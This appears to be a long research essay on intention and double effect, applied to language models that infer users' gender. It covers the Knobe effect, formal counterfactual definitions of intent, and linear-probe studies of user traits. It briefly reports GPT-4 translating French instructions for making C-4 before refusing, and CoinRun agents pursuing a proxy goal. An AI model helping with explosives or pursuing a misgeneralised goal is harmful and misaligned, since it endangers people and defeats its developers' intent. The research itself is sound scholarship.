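Warren Quinn tried to save the doctrine without defining closeness. He distinguishes direct from indirect harmful agency. Agency is direct when harm comes to people at least partly from the agent's "deliberately involving them in something in order to further his purpose", and their involvement itself serves that purpose. It is indirect when the agent intends no such involvement, or when the involvement doesn't contribute to the harm. Terror Bomber is a direct agent even if he needs the children only to seem dead, because he deliberately involves them in an explosion that kills them. Strategic Bomber is an indirect agent because involving the children doesn't serve his purpose.

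In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) argues that the wrong of harmful direct agency includes an offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes. He holds that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, but that it can still be permissible.

On this account, a company that tailors advice to keep its customers can't defend itself by saying that it never wanted anyone to give up medicine, or that it relied on hobbies rather than gender. It involves the user in a conversation designed to hold her attention, and the harm comes from that conversation. However, Quinn restricts direct agency to cases in which the agent violates someone's rights, and whether tailored advice violates a right is disputed.

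Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that Quinn's definition covers too much. As worded, it could apply to someone who intends something good for the victim but harms her inadvertently, so it would cover a well-meaning adviser as well as the company. Requiring the involvement to be somewhat bad for the victim still gives odd results. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out but feels awkward with Sam sitting nearby, so he gets Sam to leave by lying about some music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something for his own purpose, and Sam died as a result, but Jack hardly resembles a terror bomber.

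One could require the harm to come from the exact aspect of the victim's involvement that served the agent's purpose. That clears Jack, who needed Sam only to be out of the library. But it may also clear Terror Bomber, since he needed the children only to seem dead. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still has to say how close the harm must be to what the agent strictly intends, which is the problem he set out to avoid.

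### Whether intention settles permissibility

Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon reject the doctrine on the more basic ground that an act's permissibility does not ultimately depend on what the agent intends. Thomson imagines a patient in terrible pain who needs a dose of morphine large enough to kill. If the only doctor available would give it in order to kill the patient, the doctrine seems to forbid the injection, and the patient must go on suffering. She finds this unbelievable. Similarly, a pilot who asks whether he may drop his bombs needs to know about the target and the likely casualties, and it would be strange to tell him to examine his motives.

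Scanlon separates the question of whether there was sufficient reason for an act from the question of how well the agent decided. Terror Bomber's intention bears on how well he decided. Scanlon thinks his act is impermissible because frightening a population by killing civilians is not the kind of military advantage that could justify killing them, whatever the pilot intends. In the dancer's case, a developer who took this approach would ask what the advice does to users and whether anything justifies it, and would care much less about whether the model intends to use gender.

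A defender of the doctrine can reply that an intention is part of a plan, not just a feeling discovered by introspection, and that a pilot deciding what to do is choosing between plans. Terror Bomber's plan includes following the children if they move, which might well happen, so he would act differently from a pilot who only foresees their deaths. Defenders can also ask why demoralising the enemy shouldn't count as a military advantage, given that it may end a war sooner than destroying a factory would. If the answer is that demoralisation works through civilian deaths, it seems to rely on the distinction between means and side effects.

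Discrimination is a difficult case for Thomson and Scanlon because the agent's reasons seem to matter a great deal. Two landlords may turn away the same applicant, one because he can't afford the rent and the other because of his race. Many people would say that only the second has wronged him. Scanlon can account for some such cases because he allows that an agent's reasons may change what an act means to the people it affects, and that this meaning can affect whether the act is permissible. A model's reasons, if it has any, might not carry the same meaning. The applicant loses the flat either way, but being turned away by someone who despises him is a different experience from being turned away by a system that has no view of him.

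Roughley also rejects the doctrine but draws on both sides of the debate. In his account, a rational person who foresees a side effect and acts anyway accepts it, as someone who drinks gin to get drunk accepts the risk of a hangover. He argues that people's responsibility for a result should depend on how likely they thought it was, and that we can evaluate their attitudes separately. Neither principle explicitly mentions intention. His view would support the regretful developer's critics, because the company knows that the effect is very likely and has chosen to accept it.

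### How people judge side effects

The backsolving that Delaney warns about is common. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave people in a Manhattan park a story about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

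According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments with language models as participants, 39 people read each version. Of those who read about harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about help said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe repeated the comparison with 42 people, using a story about a lieutenant whose order either puts soldiers in danger or takes them out of it, and the figures were 77% and 30%. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found a larger gap, 90.5% against 7.5%.

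The chairman appears to have the same attitude to the environment in both stories. Knobe's explanation is that moral judgement affects what we count as intentional, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use intention as a neutral basis for moral judgement. Other researchers think people infer something further about a chairman who is willing to do harm. The wording of the question also matters. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, people who could choose among several descriptions distinguished bringing about a bad side effect "knowingly" from doing so intentionally, and rarely said the agent had done so intentionally. Bratman would not infer from "he harmed it intentionally" that the chairman intended the harm.

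A developer that says "we don't care about gender, we just want engagement" sounds much like Knobe's chairman, and many people would probably say that it skewed its advice intentionally. *The Group Knobe Effect* also found the effect in judgements about groups.

The results are less consistent for machines. *You Did That on Purpose!* (2024) compared a human with two robots and found the Knobe effect for the human and for a lifelike android, but not for a less human-looking humanoid robot. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people generally blamed AI agents about as much as they blamed humans or corporations. However, participants attributed less knowledge to an AI agent, and blamed it less, when it caused harm than when it was lucky and didn't. Stuart and Kneer suspect that people are trying to avoid a situation in which nobody is responsible, but they call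 this only their favourite hypothesis.

Studies conflict on whether people are more likely to attribute a prejudiced motive to an algorithm or to a human when either discriminates. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman and colleagues, 2022) found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, because they were less inclined to attribute a prejudiced motive to the algorithm. They were also less likely to hold the company legally liable, and gave the company less credit when an algorithm reduced gender inequality. But *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) found, across four studies with 1,252 people, that participants saw an algorithm as more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing.

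Part of the explanation may be how much freedom people think the system had. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants assigned more causal responsibility to the human when the human had set both the goal and the means, and more to the AI when the AI had chosen the means. The AI also chooses the means in the dancer's case, because she asks for career advice and the model selects what to base it on.

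## Formal definitions of intention applied to a model

If people's judgements about intention depend on how much they dislike the outcome, as Knobe's chairman case suggests, a definition that gives the same answer whoever applies it would help. Computer scientists have proposed several, but *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on one as an open problem, and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown call the attempt the road to hell in their textbook on multi-agent systems. Still, some of the proposals are based on one simple idea, which gives fairly clear answers about a model that guesses its user's gender.

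### Losing the reason to act

*The Reasons that Agents Act*, by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, introduces its idea of intention with the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would not want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to collect the money but does not intend to destroy the car. An agent can also intend the means to its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them.

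*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention mathematically. The agent has a set of possible actions, a probability for each way the world might be, and a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete outcome according to how good it is for the agent. The agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility (the average utility across the ways the world might be, weighted by their probabilities). It intends the action itself if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility.

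What the agent is trying to affect takes a second step. Suppose it does $a$ when it could have done $a'$. It intends to affect a variable, such as whether the insurer pays, if that variable belongs to a set $S$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[U(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a'}\; \mathbb{E}[U(a' \text{ with } S \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would have left it})]$$

and no smaller part of $S$ satisfies the inequality. In other words, once $S$ is settled, some alternative is at least as good. The condition about smaller parts excludes Alice's car, because the insurance money satisfies the inequality without it.

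The set can have several members because people often act for several reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and he gains equally from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and he would still plant it to kill Rufus if Sibella were going to die anyway. He would stay at home only if both were going to die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

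A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value of a variable only if it thinks that value is possible and no other possible value would be better for the agent.

### A recommender and a sleeping user

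Ward and colleagues found a flaw in this last step. They imagine a recommender system that scores 1 if a user watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. The user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and the system knows which. The user will watch anything that matches this taste and anything addictive. The system can therefore always score 1, either by matching the user's taste or by showing addictive material every time. In both cases it intends the user to watch, because any choice would score just as well if the user were certain to watch.

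Suppose the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system its best score. Nothing the system shows can make this happen. But because this is the best outcome that might occur, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the system intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep, and does not intend the ordinary watching that its choices produce.

Ward and colleagues repair the definition by considering each set of circumstances separately. An agent intentionally causes an outcome in particular circumstances if guaranteeing that outcome there, along with any others needed, would make an alternative decision just as good. The set of guaranteed outcomes and circumstances must include nothing superfluous. The system therefore doesn't intentionally cause the sleeping user to "watch", because he would do so whatever it did. Ward and colleagues also prove that an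 agent can intentionally cause only outcomes that its decision causes according to its own model of the world.

The recommender reads the user's taste and can act on it, but its choice does not affect that taste, so it cannot intend the taste. The same would be true if it read a sensitive attribute, such as the user's gender, instead.

### Asking about gender

A model can, however, intend to find out a user's gender. Suppose that it can offer suggestion A or suggestion B, and that it scores 1 if the user accepts and 0 otherwise. From cues in the conversation, it puts a probability of 0.8 on the user being a woman. With invented rates of acceptance, its expected scores are as follows:

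| | Women accept | Men accept | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 |

If it has to choose now, it should offer A. If it could learn the user's gender first, it would offer A to a woman and B to a man, and its expected score would be

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.68.$$

Learning the gender is therefore worth 0.06, which decision theorists call the value of information. But asking takes up the user's time and may annoy her. If these drawbacks amount to less than 0.06, the model should ask.

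*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built to follow this rule. Each agent prompts a language model to estimate how likely each possible user preference is and to predict the likely answers to each candidate question. It asks the best question only if the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. The tasks included choosing flights and shopping online. The agents inferred preferences rather than gender, but the calculation is the same.

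Suppose that asking a question lowers the score by 0.02. Asking then has an expected score of 0.66, against 0.62 for offering A straight away. If the model were certain to learn the user's gender without asking, not asking would score 0.68 and the model would have no reason to ask. It therefore asks in order to learn the user's gender. A model of this kind clearly intends to draw the inference, which is one of the four possible meanings of "intending an attribute".

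The two definitions give different results for which answer the model intends to get. If everyone answered "woman", the model would always offer A and score 0.62, before subtracting the penalty for asking. If everyone answered "man", it would always offer B and score 0.44. The score is higher with "woman", so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the model intends to hear that the user is a woman. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends to hear that the user is a man, provided the rule for choosing a suggestion stays the same. An answer of "woman" leaves the suggestion at A, so the only reason to ask is the one-in-five chance that the user is a man. This second result seems closer to the truth, since the model has no influence over which answer it gets and asks in case its guess is wrong.

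An agent could also want the information for its own sake. Suppose men accepted B only 20% of the time. A would then be the better suggestion for everyone, so learning the user's gender would not improve the choice, although it would still remove about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares an agent that weighs the value of information with a variant that seeks as much information as possible, subject to a penalty for sending messages. The variant might ask about gender even here, and learning it would be an end rather than a means. An agent may also ask a question for reasons unrelated to information. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that a question whose answer changes nothing may still be polite or help build a relationship.

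### Forming an estimate without choosing to

The definitions treat the estimate of 0.8, which the model in this example had before it considered asking, differently from what it learns by asking. Ward and colleagues represent a situation as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with the agent's decision and utility marked. They prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the outcome, to the utility. When the model asks a question, its knowledge of the answer lies on such a path, but the estimate of 0.8 does not, because the network computes it from the conversation before producing any of its reply. One could also treat the estimate as a step inside the rule that turns text into suggestions, in which case it would not appear in the diagram.

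Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's requirement of an alternative leads to the same conclusion. They argue that a person with epilepsy does not intend to have a seizure because he could not have done otherwise. Similarly, a network cannot process a message without running its layers, and the estimate is part of what those layers compute. The adviser who merely notices her client's gender also has little choice about noticing it.

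Written reasoning is a borderline case. Many models now produce a long passage of text before they answer, and one might write that the user mentions dance classes and is therefore probably a woman. The model could have left that sentence out, so any conclusion it reaches by writing it comes after a choice. If the model would leave the sentence out whenever the user had already stated a gender, the test implies that it wrote the sentence to work out the user's gender.

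The result also changes if the developer is the agent. The decision to train a network causes it to form estimates of gender. But a developer who only wants good predictions of text would train the network even if something else guaranteed those estimates, so the estimates are a side effect of training.

The model may still use gender. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that a "response incentive" on a variable exists when every optimal policy responds to changes in that variable. They imagine a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects grades, while gender affects neither. Every optimal prediction therefore responds to race through the school, even though the predictor never sees race and would gain nothing from seeing it. An optimal prediction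 need not respond to gender, although the predictor can see it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a response incentive on a sensitive attribute exists exactly when all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing a person's attribute could change the decision.

The model that offers A and B is in a similar situation. A has the higher expected score whenever the probability that the user is a woman exceeds 0.5. If a mention of boxing lowers that probability to 0.2, B scores 0.56 and A scores 0.38, so the best policy is to offer A to dancers and B to boxers. If gender influences people's hobbies, this policy responds to gender. However, a response incentive describes what the best policies would do in a given situation, not why a particular network behaves as it does, so it can only partly replace a definition of intending to use an attribute. Such a definition is hard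 to express in a framework where agents can intend only outcomes.

### The gap between women and men

Suppose half of all users are women, and 80% of women mention dancing while 20% mention boxing, with the proportions reversed for men. The model will then offer A to 80% of women and 20% of men, a gap of 60 percentage points. Its average score will be 0.59, compared with 0.5 if it offered everyone the same suggestion.

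The gap is a side effect under both counterfactual definitions. The model's score depends on whether each user accepts, not on how the two groups compare. If the gap were going to exist anyway, offering A to dancers and B to boxers would raise the score just as much. If the offers were based on each user's stated gender, the gap would grow to 100 points but would still be a side effect. The result would be different if human raters had rewarded stereotyped suggestions for their own sake, because the stereotyping would then contribute directly to the score.

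This argument is somewhat artificial, because the gap cannot stay at 60 points if everyone gets the same suggestion. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge a related difficulty. In one version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley towards a man whose body will stop it before it reaches five other people. That person intends the collision but not the man's death if the diagram has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if a single variable stands for both. This is the closeness problem again, and the mathematics does not resolve it, because the answer depends on how someone chooses to draw the diagram. A later gap, such as the difference between the shares of women and men who become nurses, is easier to separate from the suggestions, and it is also a side effect.

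Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law instead and wants some side effects to count as intended. He gives three main definitions:

- **Direct intent.** The agent could have acted differently, was able to observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The aim can be implicit, which requires only that some alternative was less likely, by the agent's own estimate, to cause the result.
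- **Oblique intent.** The agent intends some other result and is almost certain that the side effect will follow, either from the action itself or from the action's success.
- **Ulterior intent.** The agent can foresee future circumstances in which it would intend the result, and is already committed to acting in that way if they arise.

In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent to a man who bombs a plane for the insurance money, and finds that he does not intend the passengers' deaths. Ashton then adds a rule for oblique intent with an adjustable confidence threshold. The rule applies even if the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, so it avoids the difficulty that the English "virtual certainty" test has with plans that may fail.

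Ashton's definition of oblique intent could cover the gap in suggestions, because the gap is practically certain to appear across thousands of users. But the definition depends on what the agent itself foresees, and a model that handles one conversation at a time may have no estimate of the gap.

Taken literally, the provision for implicit aims goes further and makes the gap directly intended if the model foresees it, because offering everyone A would have made the gap less likely. By the same reasoning, the plane bomber directly intends the passengers' deaths, since he could have left the bomb at home, yet Ashton classes those deaths as obliquely intended. He defends the provision by noting that courts infer aims from conduct. That is a good reason to treat an avoidable result as evidence of an aim, but a weaker reason to make avoidability part of the definition.

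The concept of ulterior intent fits deployed models surprisingly well. Ashton suggests that an algorithm whose policy no longer changes is arguably committed to what it will do in each situation, and most language models have fixed parameters during use. A model that would ask about gender whenever the answer was useful enough to justify asking could therefore have a standing intention to do so before any user arrived, if it could foresee such conversations. Ashton recognises the awkward consequence that an algorithm with a conditional plan to commit a crime might already be guilty of an attempt when its owner switched it on.

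### Whether a network has a utility function or options

The worked example stipulates the model's goals and available actions. Ashton objects that both counterfactual definitions available to him in 2021 assumed an agent maximises a known utility function, although real agents may have limited rationality. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's version also requires a utility for combinations of events that make little sense, such as an insurance payment for a plane that never exploded. Ashton's own rule for oblique intent does not refer directly to utility, but it applies only to agents that directly intend something else.

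A network may have learned to pursue something other than its training score, so that score may not be the right utility function to use for it. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on that version, the agent continued to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behavior, even though its training had rewarded that. An agent trained with the coin in many different places did go for the coin. A language model trained on human ratings could similarly be pursuing approval, helpfulness, a familiar pattern of conversation or nothing at all.

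Randomness is another difficulty. A model might offer A seven times in ten and B the other three. Offering B has an expected score of 0.44, compared with 0.62 for A, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the model never intends to offer B, as if every offer of B were a mistake. Treating the mixture as a single action does not help, because its expected score is about 0.57, which is still lower than that of always offering A.

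The agent's options raise a similar problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with a chosen "reference set" of alternatives, and the choice of set can change which outcomes count as intended. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, when another job would have paid the same and pleased his parents. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her. A language model's alternatives could be the two suggestions, all the replies it might write or all the tokens it might produce next, and nothing in the network obviously makes one of these the right set.

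Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that an agent can have intentions without working through its options. They consider systems that learn by trial and error and then look up an action for each situation, with no model of what will follow. They compare this to human habits, which many philosophers regard as intentional even though people don't deliberate about them. They also cite a legal scholar's definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. Because this definition does not mention planning, a network would have fewer requirements to meet, but it would still need something that counts as wanting and believing.

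### Testing language models

Ward and colleagues try to avoid the problem by defining intention through behaviour, without a utility function. An agent intends an outcome if it changes what it does when someone guarantees that outcome, with the same ban on superfluous outcomes and circumstances. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that does as well as possible under every change to its environment and departs from its usual alternative only when it gains by doing so. Researchers have tried to find out how closely real networks resemble such an agent by measuring goal-directedness. Without these conditions on the agent, the behavioural definition is very broad. For example, a thermostat would seem to intend a room to be warm, because it stops heating the room when it is already warm enough.

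Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to OpenAI's GPT-4, which they thought fit it closely enough because it adapts to instructions across a wide range of tasks. In one case, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help instead. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues treat this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical attention.

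In another case, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. When the user said "apple", it kept hinting, so getting the user to say "apple" was not its intention. They then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first steered the user towards "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had said it. This resembles the persistence and adjustment that Bratman associates with intended means, and it is stronger evidence than a single change of answer. However, the goal came from an explicit instruction. Ward and colleagues also gave only a handful of demonstrations, in which they judged whether the meaning of the replies had changed, and they did not measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way.

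In the last case, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition wrongly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him how to make explosives, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that it may have recognised the material all along and the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4.

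If a model stops asking questions once it is told a user's gender, that is weak evidence that it was asking in order to learn the gender. People rarely ask about something they have just been told, so a network that merely imitates conversation would stop too. A more informative test would leave the gender unstated and vary whether it matters, for example by having the user ask about shoe sizes in one conversation and about converting miles in another.

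Stating the gender can also change the model's behaviour for unrelated reasons. GPT-5 nearly always refused to give career advice "as a woman", so supplying the gender in those words would cause a large change that had little to do with what the model had been trying to learn. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the user's words unchanged and working with the network's internal estimate of gender.

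## Studies that read user traits from a model's activations

To work with a network's internal estimate of a user's gender, researchers must first find it among thousands of activations. They usually look for it with linear probes, which often identify a user's traits with over 90% accuracy. This accuracy is not decisive, because a program that only counts words does about as well on some of the same conversations.

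### Training and scoring a probe

To build a probe for gender, researchers typically go through five steps:

1. They collect conversations and label each one with the user's gender.
2. They run each conversation through the model and record the activations at one layer for one token, usually the last. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
3. They fit the probe, which multiplies each activation $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability:

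$$p(\text{woman}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)}}$$

4. They score the probe on conversations that played no part in the fitting, often a fifth of the total.
5. They repeat this for every layer and see where the probe does best.

Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.8, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of zero. The total would be 2.2 and the probability 0.90. A real network has thousands of activations, each with its own weight. Together the weights define a direction in the space of activations, which is why researchers speak of a model's "gender direction".

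Accuracy has to be compared with chance, which is 0.5 for two groups of equal size and 0.25 for four. Some researchers instead report AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is again chance, and 1 is perfect.

Researchers prefer linear probes partly because a more powerful classifier might infer the user's gender from words encoded in the activations, even if the model had not. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. But a program that counts words can also predict gender with a weighted sum, so linearity alone doesn't rule out a probe that only detects words associated with gender.

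### Role-played users

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues wanted to show chatbot users what the system assumed about them. Much of the later work responds to this paper. They studied Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old. They had no suitable set of real conversations with labelled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write both sides of 13,900 conversations. For a male user, for example, they instructed the model to write a conversation that reflected his gender.

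The four traits were age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. As a check on the labels, GPT-4 guessed the traits from the transcripts. Its guesses matched the assigned labels in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not judge education unless the user had stated it. Chen and colleagues dropped a non-binary category because of problems with the data, including a tendency to conflate non-binary gender with sexual orientation.

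One study used two kinds of probe. For the "reading" probe, the researchers added the beginning of a chatbot reply, "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. For the "control" probe, which they meant to use for steering, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's last message. The added text effectively prompts the model to guess, so a reading probe shows what the model can infer when prompted. A control probe is better evidence of what the model infers without being prompted.

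Both kinds of probe did well, with the reading probes scoring between 0.94 and 0.98 and the control probes between 0.91 and 0.96. Chen, Wu and colleagues later found similar directions in several other open models while studying how such directions mediate a chatbot's replies (*What Kind of User Are You?*).

### How much the wording gives away

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score means little until one knows how predictable the trait was to begin with. Garg places each score between two reference points. The floor is the accuracy a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, and the ceiling is the accuracy that the full input would allow. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

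$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

If a probe scores 0.90 and the ceiling is 1, a floor of 0.60 means the probe recovers three quarters of the gap between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 0.88, it recovers only a sixth, and the network may have contributed very little.

For the role-played conversations, Garg's simple description consisted of weighted counts of words, pairs of neighbouring words and short runs of characters. A linear classifier learned to predict each trait from these counts, without any language model. Its accuracy was the floor:

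| Trait | Chance | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the floor. A probe can do worse than the wording-based floor because one token's activations need not preserve everything in the conversation. There is so little headroom that the share recovered is unstable (0.27 for gender and −0.24 for education), so Garg compares the raw scores directly.

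The classifier did about as well from the role-played users' turns alone, so the clues are in what those users write. When it was trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama's, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg infers that it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. The age results fit this explanation, since a classifier trained on Llama's own conversations scored 0.93 and one trained on GPT-3.5's scored 0.88. The gender results fit it less well, since the two scored 0.77 and 0.76. Llama's role-played men and women may be harder to tell apart.

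Chen and colleagues had partly anticipated this worry. They noted that accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which suggested to them that the probe was not simply picking up the raw text. However, in the early layers, little information from the rest of the conversation has reached the last token's activations, so accuracy would probably rise with depth even if the network were only collecting the words used.

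Garg states explicitly that none of this shows Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model. A network with an excellent user model would also score about 0.98 on these conversations, so they can't be used to tell whether Llama-2-Chat has one. Garg says that a proper test needs data in which the wording does not cue the trait. The data must still contain some clues, or the network would have nothing to infer the trait from, so it helps to train a probe on one kind of clue and test it on another.

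Garg reanalyzed probes that earlier researchers had trained to separate true statements about the sizes of numbers from false ones, then tested on Spanish–English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time on the translations, while a classifier that had learned only the wording of the number statements was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

### From stated traits to hints

Neplenbroek and colleagues used a design of this kind. They object that the role-played users from 2024 mostly revealed their traits through stereotypes, which made it impossible to isolate the stereotypes' effect. They trained their probes on short introductions in which a user either states a trait, such as being 16 years old, or states none. The probes had a separate "no information" answer for introductions that state no trait. The probes reached 100% accuracy on the introductions, which is unremarkable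 because the text states any trait they had to detect.

The key test used conversations in which simulated users never stated the trait. Over six rounds, they asked for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. Some mentioned neutral things, such as bread or water, and others mentioned stereotyped ones, such as miso soup for Asian users or beer for men. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. On Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

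When a user asked "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of conversations. But when one user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Stereotypes could outweigh a user's stated race as well as their stated gender. When white users talked about interests associated with another race, the probe on Gemma picked the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct such errors by steering the activations towards the stated group. With this steering, the model treated the stated group as the most likely one by the end of the conversation in more than 77% of cases. Steering towards "no information" worked much less well, and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more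 often. Perhaps the probe had learned to recognise introductions that mention no trait, rather than the absence of an inference about the user.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also trained on stated traits, using 2,500 synthetic prompts about gender, race and class. They added 500 factual or coding questions in which the user revealed nothing, and translated a quarter of all their prompts into ten other languages. Each prompt that stated a trait also mentioned someone with a different one, so the word "rich" appeared in poor users' prompts as well as rich users'. A classifier that counted single words would therefore have struggled, but one that counted pairs of words might still have managed, since "I'm poor" and "I'm rich" are different pairs. Mentioning a second person therefore does not alone answer Garg's objection, even though the probes achieved an AUC above 0.98 on the three largest of the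 four models.

The transfer to names and occupations is more convincing, because a word counter trained on statements like "I'm a woman" would learn nothing about "Emily" or "plumber". On Magistral, a model from the French company Mistral, the probes predicted the usual gender of a first name with an AUC of 0.989 and the race most associated with a surname with an AUC of 0.984. For users who mentioned their job, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probes' readings with American workforce statistics. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in exactly the same order:

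| Model | Gender reading and share of women in the job | Class reading and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

They also compared the readings with a survey in which 398 Americans placed 59 items, including names, jobs, foods and sports, on scales for gender, race and class. The probes on GPT-OSS ordered pairs of items the same way as the survey about 80% of the time for gender and race and 68% of the time for class, versus 50% for guessing.

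To check that the models use these directions, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered along them. Adding the race direction shifted the models' guesses about where a user's parents came from, between Nigeria and France. Adding the gender direction shifted their guesses about the user's first name, in proportion to the steering strength. Both tasks require the model to guess who the user is, which is where one would most expect such a direction to matter. The results are weaker evidence about ordinary requests, such as the career advice that the same researchers studied in GPT-5, whose activations outsiders cannot read.

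### The user or the topic

Even if a probe avoids Garg's objection, it may not be detecting anything about the user. Earlier research found gender, race and class associations in word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent single words and involve no user. The word "nurse" might push a network's activations towards "female" in the same way. If so, the probe's readings would follow workforce statistics even if the network had inferred nothing about the user.

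Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), two of the researchers behind the 2024 dashboard, asked in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* whether a chatbot has "a world model or a word model". They tested this with pairs of sentences such as "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", varying the brand from Kia upwards. If the probe for socioeconomic status responded only to expensive words, the two sentences should give similar readings. If it tracked the user, a stranger's car should affect the reading much less than the user's own. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car" as a middle case, because a father's wealth is evidence about his child's status. They concluded that the readings reflected a model of the user.

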